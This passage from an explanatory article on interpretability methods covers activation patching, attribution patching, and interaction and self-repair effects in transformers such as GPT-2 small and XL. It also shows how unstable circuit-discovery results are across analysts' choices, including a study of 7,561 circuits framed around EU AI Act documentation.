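Neighboring windows also share nine of their ten layers, which smooths the curve whatever the model is doing. Suppose the effects of separate layers added up. If only layer 15 mattered, all ten windows containing it would show the same effect, and the graph would have a plateau. If layers 10 to 19 mattered equally, the graph would peak at layer 14 even though that layer mattered no more than the others, because only the window plotted there covers all ten.

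Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP block of GPT-2 XL separately and summed the results over windows of three, five and ten layers. Restoring the layers in each window together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those sums, respectively. The peak for single layers was weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that several layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone, or that restoring a whole run of layers may keep corrupted information from passing through it. In either case, the measurement gives the effect of the whole window but does not divide it among the layers. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

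### Facts at the last subject token

Meng and colleagues averaged their traces over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. At the same token, restoring a window of MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, in the late layers.

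The early site, at the end of the subject's name, was the surprising one. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of "Space Needle" cannot reflect the later words "is in the city of". The traces suggested that the model retrieves facts about a subject as soon as it has processed the name, before it reaches the words that specify which fact is needed.

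To test the role of the MLP blocks, the researchers restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring one of the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. This difference did not appear when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. The clean vector from a low layer apparently had to pass through the middle MLP blocks before it could help the model answer.

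The finding was influential partly because it led to a specific hypothesis about which kind of component recalls a fact, in which layers, and at which token. It also fitted earlier work that described MLP layers as memories, and it suggested which weights to edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, repeated the traces in GPT-J and used them to choose a range of MLP layers to edit.

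Researchers have since applied the method to models other than GPT-style transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, which has a different architecture. It replaced the subject with another one, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise, and also restored windows of ten layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP blocks, and a late site dominated by attention.

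The average pattern does not hold for every fact. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi". In some traces, no MLP window within the subject's name had much effect.

### Attribution patching

A few hundred restoration runs are feasible, but patching every neuron may not be. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one would take a separate run.

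Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. For any component,

estimated change in score = sum over the activation's entries of (replacement value − current value) × gradient

The current values and the gradient come from the clean run for noising and from the corrupted run for denoising. The researcher needs only one forward run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every component together. Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL, with a 100-token prompt, takes 120,000 runs with ordinary patching. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

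The formula approximates the change in the model's score as linear. Nanda found this approximation decent for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but bad for large ones, such as replacing the whole residual stream. He proposed using it to find candidate components, which researchers can then check with real patches. Those checks catch false positives, but false negatives are harder to catch because nobody checks a component whose estimated effect is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives.

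A gradient can greatly underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. An attention head uses the softmax function to divide its attention among tokens, and softmax becomes almost flat when one token gets nearly all the attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first leads by 8 points in the scores that softmax takes as input. The first token then gets 99.97% of the attention, and small changes to its lead make almost no difference. If a patch turns the lead of 8 into a deficit of 2, the token's share falls to 12%, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points.

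The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly but lowers it by 4.5 through its influence on a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues' revised method, AtP\*, has a correction for each problem. To handle saturation, it recalculates the attention exactly after each change to a query or key, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. To handle cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, makes an estimate each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer responsible for the −4.5 gives an estimate of 5, so the component no longer looks irrelevant.

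Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other shortcuts they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. But AtP\* can still miss components, so they also suggest patching random subsets of the lower-ranked ones, which puts a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect. They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers or windows, which are the units of most causal tracing.

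Later work has extended attribution patching or tried to make it more accurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score edges and removed the least important ones, which recovered circuits better than existing automated methods. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different way of tracing an output back through a network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that most of the error comes from the curvature of the score, which researchers can estimate with one additional calculation. The corrections aim to reproduce the result of a real patch, so even a perfect one would not resolve any ambiguity that remains after real patching.

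### From a patch to a location

A real patch gives stronger evidence than a correlation. If restoring a window of MLP outputs at the end of "Space Needle" brings back "Seattle", those outputs affect the answer, at least for this prompt and this kind of noise. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that such evidence supports a claim about the effect of the chosen intervention, but "not yet a unique localisation". A different window might restore the answer just as well. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

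Restoring the answer also doesn't show that the model needs those outputs. To test that, a researcher has to put corrupted outputs into the clean run and see whether "Seattle" becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

The patch does not establish whether the weights at that location store the fact. It would bring back "Seattle" whether the restored activations contain "Seattle" along with other facts about the building, or only identify the building clearly enough for later layers to look up its city.

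## Why can a component's measured effect misstate its role?

A component's measured effect depends on the state of the rest of the model during the measurement. Noising and denoising produce different states, so they can give the same component very different scores even when both measurements are exact.

### Two switches

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that work like switches. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The score is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

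Suppose either switch is enough for the right answer. Noising A turns it off in the clean run, but B is still on, so the score stays at 1 and A has an effect of 0. Denoising A turns it on in the corrupted run, which raises the score from 0 to 1, so A has an effect of 1. Now suppose the model needs both switches. Turning A off in the clean run lowers the score from 1 to 0, while turning it on in the corrupted run leaves the score at 0 because B is still off.

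| Model | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Either switch is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both switches are needed | 1 | 0 |

The results for B are the same. In the first model, a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither component matters, and one who used only denoising would conclude that each one produces the entire answer.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

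Philosophers know this problem from theories of causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that patching relies on a counterfactual test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under this test.

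Ablation can misstate a component's role when an effect is overdetermined. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that overdetermination usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Mueller argues that ablation would find the first cause but miss the second until someone removed the first. That is true only if the backup does not fully compensate for the loss of the first cause. If Billy's rock is certain to hit, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw, and ablation misses both causes.

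Something close to overdetermination can arise when a component's response levels off. Suppose two neurons both activate a third, and either one alone brings it to 95% of its maximum. Ablating one lowers the third neuron's activation by only 5%, so a researcher who keeps only components whose effects exceed some minimum may discard both. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in these models are usually at least partly additive, so redundancy is more likely to shrink a component's measured effect than to erase it.

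The counterfactual test can also miss a component that matters only for an intermediate step. Suppose a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit from a 70-million-parameter model. The circuit included a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing earlier that produced it, because the original analysis kept only what changed the final answer. When he measured effects on the feature itself, he found a chain leading to it from features that detect particular numbers.

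### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap between noising and denoising. Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a′* the corrupted prompt, and *M*(*a*) and *M*(*a′*) the component's activations on each. *Y*(*a*) is the score on the clean prompt, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) is the score on the clean prompt when the component has its corrupted activation. Then

noising effect = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*))

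pure indirect effect = *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*)

interaction = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) + *Y*(*a′*)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect. Adding the second and third lines cancels two terms and leaves the first line, so

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction.

The interaction is therefore the extra effect a component has when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

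If either switch is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the noising effect, which is the denoising effect plus the interaction, is 1 − 1 = 0. If the model needs both, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. If each switch adds 0.5 to the score, the interaction is zero and the two methods give the same effect. In the earlier example of an MLP block that helps a model choose "Rome" over "Paris", the denoising effect was 3 and the noising effect was 1, so the interaction was −2.

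The total difference between the two prompts also splits into parts:

*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*) = pure effect of the component + pure effect of everything else + interaction

For the two kinds of switches, this gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 and 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. In the second case, the whole effect comes from the interaction between the switches. Noising assigns all of it to whichever switch the researcher tests, and denoising assigns none of it to either. Nothing in the model determines how to divide the effect between the switches.

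Patching one component at a time avoids the correlations that make harmless DNA variants look causal, but interactions remain, as they do between genes.

Papers use the term "natural indirect effect" for different quantities. Judea Pearl defined it in 2001 as the quantity that denoising measures, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following later work in statistics, use it for the noising effect.

### Why a transformer always has a bypass

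In a transformer, some other part of the model always plays the role of switch B. Whatever is already in the residual stream continues past each head or MLP block, and information can also get around a head through the other heads in its layer. Patching a component changes its contribution but not the signal that bypasses it. Later layers receive only the sum of the two and apply nonlinear functions to it, so the effect of changing one can depend on the other.

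Suppose the later layers just squared the sum. If switching prompts changes the component's output by *m* and the bypass by *b*, the interaction is exactly 2*mb*. Prompts that halve both changes reduce it to a quarter. If the later layers were linear, there would be no interaction at all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version:

size of the interaction ≤ change in the component's output × change in the bypass × maximum curvature of the later computation

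Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions. To test this, the researchers ranked all the attention heads in several models by noising effect and by pure effect, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 0.996 |
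| Indirect objects, with the two names swapped in the corrupted prompt | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for indirect objects (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for years (GPT-2 XL). At that level, a head's rank by one method barely predicts its rank by the other.

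Similar wording in two prompts does not guarantee a small interaction. In the years task, the prompts differ in only two digits, but the rankings diverge. The bound on the interaction depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is, and neither can be determined from the prompts' text.

Researchers often test localization methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from known algorithms, because the right answer is then known. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of prompts, because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream. A method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a model trained on text.

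### Good heads with bad scores

The 26-head circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small shows how interactions affect individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the corrupted prompt in each pair contained three unrelated names. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of all 144 heads.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
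|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| L10H7 | Pushes against the right name | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but its interaction cancels nearly 90% of that effect. Noising misstates the role of L9H6, the other main name mover in layer 9, even more. Ablating L9H6 in the clean run makes the model slightly better at the task, so a head that copies the right name ranks among the most harmful in the model.

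The pure effect understates the role of L8H6 and L5H5, which help the model ignore "John" because the name has occurred before. When the corrupted sentence contains three other names, "Mary" is no longer there to copy, so restoring a signal to ignore "John" can't bring back the right answer. These heads matter only in combination with other heads that are processing the original sentence.

All these figures are averages across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than the average, so even an accurate average can poorly describe what a head does on a single prompt.

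### Removing more and losing less

Components also interact when a researcher ablates them together. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than for the circuit heads alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

For two groups of components,

effect of ablating both = effect of ablating the first + effect of ablating the second + cross-interaction.

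Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is present. The cross-interaction was −2.52, and the terms add up to 3.68 apart from rounding. Once the circuit is ablated, the outside heads then push the model toward the wrong name, since ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The intact model's logit difference is about 3.6, so removing only the circuit would make the model favor the wrong name, and removing the other heads too would bring the logit difference close to zero.

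The sign of a cross-interaction has the opposite meaning from that of the single-component interaction above. A positive cross-interaction means that each group matters more once the other is ablated. For the two switches, it is +1 if either is enough, since ablating each alone causes no drop and ablating both causes a drop of 1. If both are needed, ablating each alone causes a drop of 1 and so does ablating both, so the cross-interaction is −1. The signs flip because the single-component formula measures how the effect changes when the rest of the model is clean, whereas the cross-interaction measures how it changes when the other group is ablated.

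Both kinds occur in GPT-2 small. The heads that detect the repeated name feed the S-inhibition heads, and all 36 pairs of heads from these two stages have negative cross-interactions, as expected of steps in a chain. In the task with years, ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374, ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The sum of the separate drops understates the joint drop by 0.216, which suggests that each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

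With more than two components, every combination has its own term. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million interaction terms in addition to the 26 individual effects.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy while checking their circuit. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name mover heads together, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now moving the name to the output. They took the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four closely resembled the original name movers, while the others behaved differently, for instance by copying both names. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to work without them.

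But the same thing happens without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without it. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect also includes every change in later layers caused by removing it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer might be expected to also damage the later layers that depend on it.

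In examples studied by McGrath and colleagues, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers ask whether the component responsible for the answer is the layer that produces it in the intact model or the parts that compensate when that layer is removed.

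In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on ordinary text by ablating one head at a time in models from several families. They defined self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied so much from word to word that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Because of this variation, no single correction factor could convert an ablation score into a head's true contribution.

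Part of the repair came from normalization rather than from another head or MLP block. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. The output of a head that strongly supports the right answer often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

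### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate for damage are doing what they always do, not responding to the damage as the word "repair" suggests. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgment of whether a statement was true. They changed those neurons in steps, from their normal values to the values they would have for the opposite judgment, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

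Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons in the intact model and oppose them less as their signal weakens. Ablating the main neurons also removes most of this opposition, so the score falls by less than those neurons had contributed. In GPT-2 small, the strongest counterweight to two of the name movers was L10H7, the head that normally opposes the correct name. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similarly gradual response in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one by one, the opposition to them fell nearly to zero and the contribution from backup heads grew.

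Ahmad and colleagues propose that each response follows a straight line, but their data support only the claim that it is smooth. They fitted lines to measurements at three signal strengths and tested them at strengths in between, where interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted the results better. They selected the units for their connection with words like "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. The smooth response is still evidence against the idea that these units stay idle until something breaks.

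### Which heads are the backups?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether each of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small mattered more once the name movers were removed. For three of the four that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the noising effect changed by at most 0.02. For the fourth, L10H6, it rose by 0.10.

The largest changes were in heads that behave less like name movers. L10H2 copies both names, and its effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31. L11H2 attends more to the subject's name and normally hurts performance, but its effect rose from −0.36 to +0.24. Ahmad and colleagues used a different measure and also found that these two heads responded more than the other backup heads they tested. They found no measurable response in L10H1 or L10H6. They left out L9H0 because it is in the same layer as the two name movers they changed, so its output cannot depend on theirs.

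These results are consistent with the original experiment, in which Wang and colleagues chose heads by their direct influence after the ablation. A head can have a large influence then because it already had one before. L10H10, for example, has a pure effect of +0.481, the fourth largest in the model. These measurements suggest that it contributes in much the same way whether or not the main heads are present, whereas the name "backup" implies that it takes over only when they are removed.

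A third study gives more support to the original list. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew once the name movers were removed. A random head from the list of eight outranked a random head outside it about 94% of the time. Removing the name movers roughly tripled the eight heads' combined direct contribution, from +0.57 to +1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the eight at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

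The studies measured different things, which may account for much of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the difference between its predictions for two names. A few heads that respond strongly could also produce most of the group's increase. These results are good evidence that late heads compensate as a group, but much weaker evidence that any particular head does.

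Gong and colleagues also prove that ordinary measurements cannot always find a backup. They construct a case in which two components have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated separately. One takes over when the main component fails, and the other never does anything. No score based on those measurements can distinguish them. A researcher has to remove the right main component first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, their method did slightly worse than chance at finding the backups.

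### Should researchers remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against ranking components by their pure effects and ignoring the interaction, because this replaces one set of errors with another. Noising moves the four backup heads that resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. But noising also places all nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, while ranking by pure effect places only one of them there.

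Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings almost agree. But they agree partly because both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the experiment no longer tests how the model detects the repetition. Noising ranks four of the heads that help detect it outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

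Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a separate finding. A value near zero means that a component's score depends little on which prompt the rest of the model is processing. A large negative value suggests that other parts of the model do the same job as the component or counteract it, while a large positive value suggests that the component depends on other parts. In GPT-2 small, these patterns mostly matched the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads.

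The match is less useful in a model that nobody has mapped. The heads that detect repetition and the heads that push against the right name both have positive interactions, although their roles are very different. To tell them apart, researchers also need either their pure effects, which are strongly negative only for the second kind, or their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test for cross-interactions. It has many more groups of three or more heads, some of which may be separate circuits that can each do the task alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using the interactions to decide which groups to test first, but do not claim that this avoids the search.

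## Do different reasonable settings point to the same components?

Noising or denoising is only one of several choices that a researcher makes before naming a component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including the original work on causal tracing and on indirect objects, and found that no two were the same. The main choices are:

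- the corrupted prompt
- the value that replaces an ablated activation
- the metric that scores the output
- the method that searches for components
- the cutoff that determines how many components to keep
- the sample of prompts

Two researchers who choose different settings may be asking different causal questions, using procedures that give different answers to the same question, or working from different samples of prompts. Testing more prompts can settle a disagreement only if it comes from sampling.

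### Choices that change the question

Causal tracing adds noise to a prompt's subject, but a researcher can also replace the subject with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring MLP blocks at the end of the subject's name produced a clear peak around layer 16. With a replaced subject, the peak was hard to see. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject, depending on the window size.

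Noise may do more than remove information about the subject. In GPT-2 small, the name mover heads normally give 58% of their attention to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads divided their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the corrupted prompt used a real name. They therefore recommend replacing words where possible, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

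The result also depends on which word the researcher corrupts. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, but corrupting the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique. This is probably because corrupting the first two names changes the names that the heads copy.

The replacement value matters because an average, or a value from a similar prompt, preserves information that the prompts share, while zero removes it. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built to calculate the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but copying the activation from another input preserves it, so the edge seems unnecessary.

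Earlier researchers had tested three search methods on this model. The methods copied activations from other inputs, but the researchers compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that matched the methods' own type of ablation, all three were perfect. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include what makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only what determines which name.

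Changing the metric can change where a fact appears to be located. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP blocks at the last token of a subject's name and compared the total with that for the middle tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the last token's total was 1.74 times the middle tokens' total measured by probability, but only 0.77 times measured by logit difference. When they replaced the subject with a different one, the ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

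Measuring probability can also hide components that oppose the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. They therefore missed L11H10, a head that pushes against the right name. They found it when they measured the logit difference instead.

### The same settings with new prompts

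*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. The paper studies GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, choosing singular or plural verbs, and completing a range of years. The paper mostly uses EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores edges and averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean prompts.

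For each task, they created 100 new data sets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and found a circuit in each. This technique is called bootstrapping. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = number of edges in both circuits ÷ number of edges in at least one of them

The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges.

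The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages at least 0.8 on this test. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on verbs passed. It scored 1.00, but the standard settings select a circuit with a single edge in that case. GPT-2 small scored 0.67 on indirect objects, and the two Llama models scored 0.39 and 0.34.

Two circuits can score low even when they mostly agree. If they have six edges each and share five, their index is only 5/7, or 0.71. Many of the circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. On verbs, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model at least 75% of the time on average, so their instability is weak evidence about how the model does the task.

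Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. With the simplest gradient approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. Averaging the exact effects over 100 prompts would reduce the error in the average to about 5% of the effect (0.5 ÷ √100). But when many edges have similar scores, even a small error can change which ones score above the cutoff.

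Better estimates can reduce this part of the problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step. Suppose an activation stays the same in the first of two steps and rises by 4 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and estimates an effect of 4 × 2 = 8, while CEAP estimates (0 × 1) + (4 × 3) = 12. When each method was run on different samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

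A larger sample doesn't help if the model handles some prompts differently from others. The same researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the groups had almost no overlap. A circuit averaged over all the prompts would depend on the mix of templates. Méloux and colleagues found more agreement, with an average index of 0.799, when they paraphrased the prompts for the other two tasks, but they compared circuits averaged over whole data sets, which may have hidden differences between individual prompts.

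### Technical settings

Some settings shouldn't affect which components a method finds. ACDC, an automated search method, works backwards from the output and removes each edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, and the circuits varied substantially. Redundancy could explain this, because if either of two edges is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Edge attribution patching doesn't search in a random order, but its results changed when the researchers used different names in the sentences.

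There is also no obvious place to set the cutoff. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) calculated one set of edge scores for each prompt and applied nine pairs of cutoffs to it. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in one model and 0.35 in another. Parekh chose the cutoffs to remove different parts of the network, so small adjustments would probably matter less.

A circuit's accuracy may not show which setting to prefer. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of edge attribution patching on one of the Llama models. On the task with years, one configuration selected 28 edges and another selected 10, and they shared only three. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of the examples.

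The disagreement has limits, however. Varying many settings at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for this task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, but just seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

Even for a fixed circuit, the faithfulness score depends on the test. Miller and colleagues retested the 26-head circuit, which originally scored 87%, and got scores above 100% and below 0% by changing the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or individual edges.

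The order of averaging and dividing can matter just as much. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the percentage for the second prompt is 500%.

Researchers can also test more of the model than the circuit they report. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search did not select. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involves copying an earlier token. When they kept only the selected connections, measured accuracy fell by as much as 85 percentage points.

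Repeating an analysis with a different random seed would not reveal most of these problems. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 between circuits found with different seeds, for twelve combinations of model and task. All twelve circuits recovered at least 91% of the behavior in a patching test. But when the test replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, the scores ranged from 24% to 100%.

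### 7,561 circuits for one task

A 2026 study examined the combined effect of such choices on documentation required by law. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how the systems reach decisions, and circuits are a possible source of evidence. The researcher asked whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would file the same statement.

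The experiment used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. It varied seven kinds of choice, including the metric and the random seed, and took every option from published software. The researcher registered the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable result. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it occupied.

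The most common statement placed the circuit in early layers, and 41.1% of the usable combinations produced it. The next most common, at 28.5%, placed it in late layers. The chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements is

1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + the squares of the smaller shares) = 0.732.

Analysts with different settings would therefore disagree 73.2% of the time. The choice of metric matters most, but even if everyone used the same one, they would still disagree 59.4% of the time.

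The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, partly because the circuits differed in size. They ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and only about a fifth of the pairs were of equal size. A circuit with 10 edges can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one that has 10,000. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they occupied, reduced the disagreement to 27.1%, which is a fairer estimate of how often the settings change the location itself.

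This average also hides large differences. With size included in the statement, discovered circuits of equal size disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The advantage over random circuits came from the smaller circuits. At 10 edges, discovered circuits disagreed 45% of the time and random ones 73%. At 1,000 edges, discovered circuits disagreed 51% of the time and random ones never did, presumably because a large random selection always has a similar mix of layers. At 5,000 edges and above, neither kind disagreed, so the statement no longer distinguished a discovered circuit from a random one.

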